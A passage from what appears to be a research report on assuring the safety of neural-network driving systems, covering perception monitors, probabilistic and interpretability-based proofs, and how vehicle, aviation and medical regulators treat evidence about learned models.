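The rule's average score over the test images was at least 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.975 and 0.988 for EfficientDet. These averages are inflated because the rule holds automatically wherever there is no sign of a body part, which is most of any image. It also holds where the network has missed a pedestrian completely.

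The rule worked moderately well on EfficientDet as an alarm for images with missed people. At a strict threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but they caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. At a loose threshold, the alarms caught 98% of the faulty images, and 60% of them were correct. The loose threshold may not be much better than flagging every image, since all six versions of the monitor had the same best score when the scoring strongly favoured catching errors. The readers were also inaccurate, overlapping the true body parts by 6% to 42%.

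The check was more useful for finding defects. In the lowest-scoring images, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people partly hidden behind objects. Engineers can add such cases to the training data.

In the latest work in this line, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) search for violations instead of waiting for them. They make tiny changes to an image until the network breaks a rule such as "red and octagonal means stop sign", then retrain the network on the altered images. They report that this removes unwanted associations better than ordinary adversarial training, which looks only for wrong final answers, while making the network about as robust. The search can disprove a rule near a given image but can't prove it, because it may miss violations.

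### A summary in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the perception network out of its proof about an aircraft taxiing system. The network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centre line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers. The researchers replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error probabilities calculated from 11,108 labelled images.

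The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of those images. TaxiNet got 67.5% of them right but reported a left heading in 30.4% and a right heading in 2.1%. With a similar table for position and simple models of the controller and the aircraft, one can calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

The published tables are enough to calculate two steps by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead should continue, but TaxiNet's errors make the controller turn it right with probability 0.27. The controller then turns it right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past 35 degrees, so the chance of both turns is about 1%. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, adds up the probabilities of all such paths and took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, but calculating confidence intervals that allow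 for the limited data didn't get past four steps in two hours.

The model samples the error at each step independently, but errors in successive frames tend to repeat, so two wrong turns in a row may be more likely than the product of their individual probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by using separate tables for different conditions, such as bright and dark.

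Păsăreanu and colleagues used the *Prophecy* tool to extract rules that link combinations of neuron values to large errors, and included these rules in the analysis as a run-time guard. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The calculated risk also fell. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, which the model again treats as an independent draw.

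An analysis can also start from the aircraft's safety requirements and work back to the requirements on perception. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lets TaxiNet's estimates be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the conditions they must meet to keep the aircraft safe. Such derivations are still rare. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) identifies only one earlier attempt to verify a complete physical system by deriving a specification for its network and proving the two parts separately.

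Two follow-ups deal with uncertainty in the table. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the taxiing network, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) replaces each probability with a range that reflects how many images were used to estimate it.

All these analyses rely on an interface that an end-to-end car lacks. TaxiNet outputs a distance in metres and an angle in degrees, and the controller receives nothing else. A team could make the same kind of table for a pedestrian probe, but the later layers of the driving network would still receive all the other activations, so the table wouldn't determine what the car does.

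### Why understanding shortens a proof

A proof can also cover a whole network if researchers understand the network well enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows by a factor of 64 with every number added to the list.

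The researchers found that the models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the list hardly matters. These findings let the researchers prove that a model handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values. Further simplifications made the proof even shorter.

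| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat many small numbers as one case | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use the roughest approximation of attention | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. Ten unexplained terms of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but the proof must use a bound of 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combination made the guarantee worthless. They call this the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models.

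The same pessimism makes compact proofs attractive for a safety case. If a list of labelled features leaves out the one that suppresses braking near bus stops, the omission can go unnoticed. In a compact proof, that feature would count as unexplained and weaken the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

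The models in the experiment have one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends compressed explanations to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in models that do modular arithmetic. MLPs are, alongside attention, the main type of layer in a transformer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

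Other researchers aim for narrower guarantees on larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far an SAE's reconstruction can stray from a language model's activations when someone rephrases a sentence. Swapping a single word for a synonym could replace most of the top 20 features in one layer of GPT-2. Retraining the SAE reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably remained after rephrasing. The instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, since 21% of such small changes also altered its predicted next word.

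Ladner and Althoff want to join the layers by assume-guarantee reasoning, which requires each block's possible outputs to fall within the range that the next block's proof assumes. They haven't managed this yet. At one layer of GPT-2, the range they can verify is about five times too small. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove statements about attention that hold for a small neighbourhood of inputs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something similar for circuits in vision models.

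### From activations to the road

Gross and colleagues could state exactly what a correct answer was because the largest number in a list depends only on the list. But a proof about activations cannot establish whether a pedestrian is at the kerb, since that depends on the street. To connect their proofs to the street, Cheng and colleagues assume that the characterizer is right, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are representative and that conditions won't change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that tests the finished guarantee against data from the place of deployment.

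A proof could still help show that the network meets its pedestrian failure budget. Suppose a team proved that, whenever a characterizer outputs a pedestrian's position and the activations are within range, the trajectory avoids everywhere that pedestrian could reach. The network's whole budget of 9 failures in 100,000 encounters would then be available for encounters in which the characterizer is wrong or the activations are out of range.

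Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 failure-free encounters, as many as testing the trajectories directly. But the team could use recorded, labelled drives instead of a closed-loop simulator, and every missed pedestrian would count as a failure, as in the modular car's detection test. The Audi proof falls far short of this, since its characterizer had to recognise only the bend of a road, and the characterizer for vehicles in the next lane didn't work.

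## What vehicle regulators require and have accepted

A safety case also has to satisfy an authority, and an authority can "accept" a kind of evidence in three senses. A rule can require the evidence before the car can be sold. A rule can allow it by requiring the manufacturer to show that the car is safe but not specifying how. Or an authority can cite it in a published decision as a reason for approval. For a pedestrian probe, the manufacturer would have to submit the probe's results in the first case and could choose to in the second, and in the third the approval would cite them.

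Credit is the hardest of these to observe, because manufacturers usually keep their safety cases confidential. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, describes a good safety case as the product of years of proprietary development and wants everyone who reviews one to be bound by a confidentiality agreement. An authority could have relied on a probe in a file that no outsider has read, so the absence of such evidence from the public record doesn't mean that regulators have refused it.

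### Two UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that they set similar requirements for two kinds of legal system. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries outside the agreement that covers Regulation No. 185, including the United States, Canada and China. Each of these countries decides how much of the GTR to write into its own law.

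Regulation No. 185 has no legal force yet. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. No authority can approve a car under it before the end of January 2027, so there are no approval decisions yet that show which evidence authorities have credited.

A guidance document with explanations and examples is also unfinished. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The guidance can influence what authorities expect to find in a safety case, but according to *ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May draft, it adds no new obligations.

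### What a manufacturer has to submit

In March 2026, the drafting group's co-chair from Japan told the forum that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of the cars in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Tests remain part of the evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity".

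| Element | What it consists of | What it can reveal about a pedestrian the network missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures covering development, production and use | Whether the company looks for such misses |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Depends on which claims the manufacturer makes |
| Simulation, track tests and road tests | The manufacturer's own results, with evidence that the simulator is credible | Misses that lead to a bad trajectory |
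| Confirmatory tests | Extra tests to check the manufacturer's claims, optional under the GTR | The same, in far fewer encounters |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Reports on collisions, emergency manoeuvres and similar events | Misses that end in a reportable event |

Chen and colleagues divide their argument for Wayve's end-to-end system by lifecycle stage and method of work, and it would suit the first row well. Audited procedures and staff qualifications make up much of a safety management system, and neither requires the network to have parts.

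Simulation rules affect end-to-end cars more than modular ones, because the simulator has to produce convincing images. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft's credibility requirements are so prescriptive that they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

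A team could test a simulator by running the network on a real scene and a simulated copy of it, then comparing how strongly an internal pedestrian signal appears in each. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the simulator. A small difference would support the simulator less than matching trajectories would, since the trajectory also reflects everything else in the image.

Confirmatory tests can catch a crude failure or a false statement in the file, but they can't show that the failure rate is low. Suppose an authority stages 60 encounters with a dummy pedestrian and the car yields every time. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below 5%. The invented pedestrian budget allows the network at most 9 failures per 100,000 encounters, and supporting that limit would take about 33,000 trials without a failure. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the manufacturer's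 own evidence and argument.

In-service reporting covers many more encounters but records fewer kinds of failure. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain (ODD), cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications as reportable events. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb and she never steps out, the failure causes none of these events.

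Regulators are also looking for warning signs that come before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 on measures taken from outside the driving software. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Such measures need no access to the network and keep their meaning when engineers retrain it, so anyone who proposes an alarm based on activations should have to show that it adds something to them.

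### A duty to detect

One requirement in the draft GTR resembles the lost detection claim. According to Sidley, the automated driving system must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving. In an end-to-end car with no auxiliary outputs, an assessor can see only the response.

If the car correctly passes the woman at the kerb without slowing, an authority could treat the trajectory as sufficient evidence, or it could ask the manufacturer to show separately that the car detected her. The manufacturer might then offer a probe, an auxiliary output, or results from scenes in which she steps out. The requirement applies to the whole system, so it doesn't oblige anyone to identify a detector, but it gives a manufacturer a reason to offer evidence about detection.

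There is public support for something similar. In a December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, which Consumer Reports (2026) cited in its comments on the draft, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. The test would ensure that the vehicles detect and respond to other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver. In a human eye test, the person reports what they see, so nobody has to examine their brain. An end-to-end car needs a substitute for that report, and a probe could be one only if someone had first established what its output means.

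### Claims, traceability and system description

The GTR requires a safety case built from claims, arguments and evidence, so a manufacturer needs intermediate claims of some kind, and who chooses them matters for an end-to-end car. Sidley reports that the draft mandates no specific technology. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed change to the guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the general standard that the system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Their approaches could vary with their claims and argument structure, and none would be presumed better.

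A manufacturer could organize its safety argument by component, scenario or lifecycle stage. It could also use a finding about the model's internals as a premise, if it can persuade the assessor to accept it.

The industry's objections are indirect evidence that the draft required nothing from inside a network. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation went through the safety-case provisions section by section. It objected to the breadth of the documentation, the prescribed claims-arguments-evidence format, the unclear rules on independent reviewers and the exposure of trade secrets. None of its objections to those provisions concerned a duty to hand over activations. It would very probably have objected to such a duty, since it objected even to documenting the qualifications of simulation staff.

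Other requirements do bring component information into the file. The safety case must describe the system, and the June amendment covers how a driving feature responds to failures, including through redundancy or a diversity of systems. A manufacturer with a separate checker or a second driving stack would describe it there. The Alliance also says the supply-chain provisions cover component specifications and decisions about which supplier is responsible for each safety requirement. For an end-to-end car, the file could contain detailed claims about cameras, computers and brakes alongside a single claim about the network that connects them.

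Canada submitted a paper on verifying the traceability of safety claims during the drafting, on 17 November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each claim down to its evidence and back up again. This helps reviewers notice claims with no evidence, which are easy to overlook in a long file, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. A reviewer could trace the Warsaw Airbus's requirement of 12 tons on each landing gear to the requirement that the aircraft be on the ground, but the 12-ton requirement didn't capture what "on the ground" meant. Similarly, a manufacturer could trace "the network registers pedestrians" to a probe's test results without showing that the probe detects pedestrians rather than crossings.

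The authorities have not settled how to judge every requirement. A UK paper from September 2026 notes that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement.

Another UK paper, written with the Vehicle Certification Agency in October 2026, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle it goes into, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. If a company such as Wayve supplied the same software to several car makers, one audit could then cover them all. The obstacles the paper lists include the difficulty of splitting requirements between supplier and car maker, information that one party might withhold, and unclear legal responsibility. To address them, it suggests sharing the safety-management requirements and validating the system in actual vehicles. Separate approval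 would create an interface only around the driving network as a whole, not inside it.

### Artificial intelligence in the UN documents

The new rules contain little specific to AI. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the most definite point is an assumption that the software won't learn in the vehicle and change its driving in real time. In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, which represent suppliers and car makers, proposed clarifying the draft GTR's statement on AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025).

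A ban on learning in the car makes internal evidence somewhat more useful. If the weights stay fixed between releases, a probe tested on one release reads the same network for as long as that release is in use. A text on AI from the UN process, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version that needs renewed validation, verification and assessment, followed by a controlled update. Evidence from a probe would also need to be renewed for each retrained model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) reports a similar earlier recommendation from the forum that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

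In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach, an "AI management system" of audited company processes for data, model development, verification and change control. One stated advantage is that authorities could avoid product-specific AI test procedures and re-approval of model updates. This is attractive to a company that retrains every few weeks, but it is a worse fit for a safety case that relies on findings about the model's internals. Good change control doesn't show that a feature still means what it meant before an update, so someone still has to test that, even if the authority never sees the result.

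A separate UN working group has spent 2026 drafting a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. Its drafts, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, list end-to-end systems as a use of AI alongside perception, planning and motion control, and "blackbox behaviour" as a risk that arises from the model and its training. The April catalogue listed 23 risks and paired each with standards or frameworks that might help manage it.

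The version submitted in June also lists poor documentation and traceability among seven risks that affect the whole lifecycle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. The document identifies opacity as a safety problem, but its practices for managing risks are illustrative, so it doesn't make any particular kind of explanation a condition of approval. A manufacturer could cite it to support using interpretability, but an authority couldn't reject a car for departing from the document.

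Later proposals to amend the document mostly point away from the network's internals. GlobalAutoRegs lists several:

- Scenario coverage would count as a source of evidence for the assurance of AI systems.
- Nine properties of datasets, among them representativeness and traceability, would become a common thread in verification.
- Developers would re-evaluate the safety argument when monitoring shows that real conditions have drifted from the training data.
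- Safety monitors, redundant models and fallback strategies would count as ways of keeping a system controllable.

These proposals would strengthen arguments from behaviour, data and external checkers. This priority is reasonable because authorities can already assess all three to some degree, while the studies of sparse autoencoders on driving models have not yet included a closed-loop test.

### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

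On 2 October 2026, Japan directly addressed end-to-end systems in a paper to the group responsible for the new rules. The paper defines such a system as a single AI model that performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. It lists benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, and concerns about limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility, and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident.

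The paper proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, and only then consider changing the text. It does not yet propose any requirements. The safety case is among the topics assigned to expert rapporteurs. Proposed amendments from the current phase of work are due by the end of October 2027 and the final versions a year later, according to a session report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Any requirement for evidence from inside end-to-end models is therefore likely to be at least a year away, if it comes at all.

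Root-cause analysis is the most clearly connected to existing duties of Japan's three concerns. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation reads the GTR's reporting provisions as requiring manufacturers to determine root causes. The log of an end-to-end car might contain images, speeds and the planned trajectory, but no record of whether the network missed a cyclist. The European Commission had already submitted a proposal on data recording for end-to-end systems in March 2025.

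An investigator who has the recorded images and the exact software version can learn more by replaying the scene than by reading the log. They can erase the cyclist, brighten the image or change the speed input, and see which change alters the plan. If the replay suggests that the network did not detect the cyclist, a probe could help locate the layer where the information was lost. Debugging of this kind does not require a known error rate, so it is probably the easiest way for interpretability to enter regulatory practice.

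Using evidence from inside a network requires the manufacturer to keep each released version of the network and enough of the input to reproduce a decision. A regulator who wanted to make such evidence possible later could start by requiring manufacturers to keep these records, before deciding which interpretability methods are reliable.

### The EU, the UK and China

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The introductory text of Regulation 2022/1426 lists the main elements: a safety management system, parameters for relevant traffic scenarios, criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the hazards, criteria for judging validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, and data from vehicles in use. Much of the later UN approach is similar, and both sets of rules concern the system's behaviour and the manufacturer's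 process. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon, which would make compliance a condition for selling cars with these systems there.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the vehicle as a whole to be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation. It also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

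The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They would face Japan's root-cause problem in every serious accident involving an end-to-end car.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is closer to coming into effect than the British rules and more specific than the UN ones. It was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the standard was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026).

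The fallback provisions show this extra detail. If a human fails to take over when required, the car must switch on its hazard lights, be capable of changing lanes, and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An assessor can test all of this from outside the car, whatever its architecture. Detailed rules like these reduce the number of claims a manufacturer has to invent, but they can cover only situations the rule-makers thought of. For example, a car whose model contains a feature that suppresses braking near bus stops would pass every fallback test.

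### The United States

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and the national road safety agency, NHTSA, can act against defects afterwards. Cars need no federal approval before sale, so there is no federal decision in which an authority could credit a safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public about the draft GTR, including how it might relate to future domestic action, to help form the US position. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though it may still influence what US regulators regard as credible evidence.

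Consumer Reports supports the idea of safety cases but warns that, without independent assessment, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggests that NHTSA could evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to do so. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies, in effect, that a review before deployment is a form of type approval, which NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical infrastructure to carry out. It proposes auditing documents instead and concentrating enforcement on cars already in use. It also argues that no jurisdiction has the capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages.

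The Alliance may well be right about capacity, but if so, Consumer Reports' warning is more serious for internal evidence. A reader of the final document can't check a probe's reported accuracy without the data and activations. A crash test is much harder to misreport by accident, because another laboratory can buy the same car and repeat the test.

US law adds another obstacle because federal safety standards must be objective and state their requirements in terms of vehicle performance. A standard might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian at a given speed, and a tester could apply it to every model. A standard couldn't specify a direction in activation space in the same way, because each network has its own and retraining may change it. It could instead require a minimum score on a common set of labelled scenes and let each manufacturer supply its own reader of its network's activations.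 But a flexible enough reader could reach that score by learning the task itself, as control tasks showed for language models.

The Alliance suggests that documentation duties belong in ordinary regulations rather than in safety standards. This distinction is helpful because regulators could use a documentation rule to require evidence about a model's internals without treating that evidence as a measurement of the car's performance.

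For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for comments, which it plans to keep open for a year. The fifteen proposed chapters include one on safety cases and one on verification and validation. Either could cover AI or end-to-end systems, although none of the chapter titles mentions them.

NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated and driver-assistance systems. In a 2026 request, it sought to renew that programme with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven with the system engaged. This matters for any argument from experience, because no one can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

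Canada also relies on self-certification. Transport Canada asked for comments on the draft GTR by 1 May 2026, including on whether the draft is flexible enough to regulate the technology as it evolves. Canadian rules based on the GTR would still have to go through the domestic legislative process.

### Supervised systems and road trials

An end-to-end system can reach public roads earlier if a human driver supervises it. Tesla has sought European approval for its supervised driving system through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. The application combines UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, with an EU exemption procedure for new technologies that existing rules don't accommodate. The exemption procedure requires the manufacturer to supply test descriptions and results that demonstrate at least an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer may also submit other evidence.

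The human driver remains responsible for driving with such a system, so the evidence has to support a claim about the car and driver together rather than the network alone. In an invented example, the network would fail to yield in 1 of 500 encounters with a pedestrian, and an attentive driver would correct 97% of these failures. The network alone would fail in 200 of 100,000 encounters, about 22 times the allowance of 9, while the car and driver together would fail in 6, which is within the allowance. An authority could reasonably approve the supervised car while knowing little about what the network registers, if it had good evidence about the driver, such as how well the car monitors attention and how quickly people take over.

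For that reason, approval of a supervised system is weak precedent for approving the same network without a supervisor. The calculation also depends on the driver staying attentive, and drivers get used to not intervening when a network fails only once in 500 encounters. If they corrected only 90% of the failures, the combined rate would rise to 20 in 100,000, more than twice the allowance.

Wayve's road trials in Britain have similarly relied on safety drivers who can take control. The trials produce useful data on how the system drives and how often a person has to intervene. Permission for such a trial covers the trial as a whole, including the safety driver's training and the choice of route. The Automated Vehicles Act also provides for permits for automated passenger services, which can include robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Without a safety driver, the 97% in the invented example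 drops to zero, and the evidence about the network has to make up for all the safety the driver provided.

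## Evidence accepted in aviation and medicine

No authority has yet approved a car under the new UN vehicle rules, but aviation authorities have certified software for decades, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many medical devices that contain learned models. Regulators in both fields require claims about what a learned model's outputs mean and how often they are wrong, but ask for much less about what happens between input and output.

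### Why learned models fit aviation's standards badly

Aircraft software standards require engineers to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, but nobody can do this for a trained network.

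Testing standards also rely on a measure that is uninformative for neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because unexercised code may hide a fault. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

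### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Its March 2024 concept paper applies this to an "AI/ML constituent", meaning one or more learned models plus the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the constituent might include the code that turns the network's output into a position.

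The constituent has its own requirements and operational design domain. Developers must show that the data represent that domain, that the trained model meets its requirements on independent data, and that it still does so on the aircraft's hardware. They must also give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to test it.

A textbook bound shows what such a number can and can't do. If a fixed model has an error rate *e* on *n* independent test examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

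e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million examples. For a model that makes no errors, the 3/*n* rule requires far fewer examples. The bound doesn't depend on how the network works inside, but it assumes that the test examples come from the conditions the aircraft will meet.

EASA's concept paper covers only AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that acts under a person's oversight (Level 2). For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no constituents with items at assurance levels A or B, the two highest, which aviation reserves for the most dangerous failures. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. A robotaxi has no supervising driver, and a failure of its network can kill someone, so its aviation equivalent would probably fall outside both the AI levels EASA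 covers and the assurance levels it accepts.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need. Its objectives for the first group come closest to requiring evidence from inside a model.

| Objectives | What the applicant has to provide | Is access to the network's internals necessary? |
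|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | A list of who needs explanations, and what for | No |
| EXP-03 | Documented methods that meet those needs | It depends on the method |
| EXP-04 and EXP-07 | A measure of confidence in the output, and monitoring of it | Not necessarily |
| EXP-05 and EXP-06 | Monitoring that inputs and outputs stay within set limits | No |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Recorded data that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Mostly no |

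EXP-03 leaves the choice of method open. EASA's examples for image networks include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network and producing saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

The explanations are supposed to support at least three goals, including the absence of unintended behaviours. Saliency maps might reveal that a landing system relies on the grass beside the runway but, like sparse features, they can't rule out other shortcuts. EASA seems aware of this limitation. It considers explanations impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance, and provides separately for residual risk when nobody can open the "black box" far enough.

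EASA also treats an explanation as something that can go out of date. If an approved model moves to a new airport, the applicant has to address EXP-03 again. A move to different computing hardware doesn't require this, although the monitoring and recording objectives still apply. The recordings have to let accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, but EASA doesn't specifically ask for activations.

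A pilot needs a different kind of explanation. On final approach, a pilot could use a message such as "runway markings not visible" but would be distracted by a list of active features. EASA's proposed criteria for these explanations include relevance, timeliness and validity. Validity is the hardest of the three to meet, as the written reasons of driving models showed.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

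On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a response to the EU's AI Act that proposes turning parts of the agency's guidance into detailed specifications. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The first covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The second is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but EASA's (2026) status paper for a September conference doesn't list it among recent publications.

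According to the same status paper, requirements passed down from the system level may not fully describe a learned model's behaviour. The paper suggests questions for applicants about intended function, datasets, verification and monitoring, and says explanations should fit the safety and operational context. An applicant could answer all of these questions without making a claim about any particular internal feature of the model.

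In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This draft is the first to cover Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present and are the nearest aviation equivalent of a robotaxi. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has worked from individual projects instead of writing a general framework first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early one, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. The two agreed in an approved issue paper that this kind of evidence could show compliance. (Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins.)

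This was about the easiest case available. The function was at level D, a pilot made every decision, and the network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation. Engineers could therefore compare the network with that algorithm, whereas nobody has an equivalent algorithm for driving through a crowded junction.

The FAA has also told industry that it expects requirements and evidence for these properties of a trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. An applicant could measure all of these from data, inputs and outputs. Consistent with this, the FAA's main complaint about the draft joint US-European standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is that it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

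Bezzecchi and colleagues expected that standard to appear in mid-2026 and to cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it, still listed it as under development in its June annual report (EUROCAE, 2026). The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Research has moved ahead of policy, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through premise-based safety arguments for a system at level A, the highest.

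### Two eye-scan systems with a readable middle

Medicine is a clearer test of whether a regulator gives credit for an intermediate step, because some diagnostic systems are designed with one. IDx-DR checks photographs taken at a primary care clinic for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Separate detectors identify signs such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs to recommend either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. An engineer could compare each detector's output with lesions marked by an ophthalmologist, much as the modular car's team tests its pedestrian detector.

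The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 (DEN180001). The main evidence was a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, which gave a reference answer for each patient.

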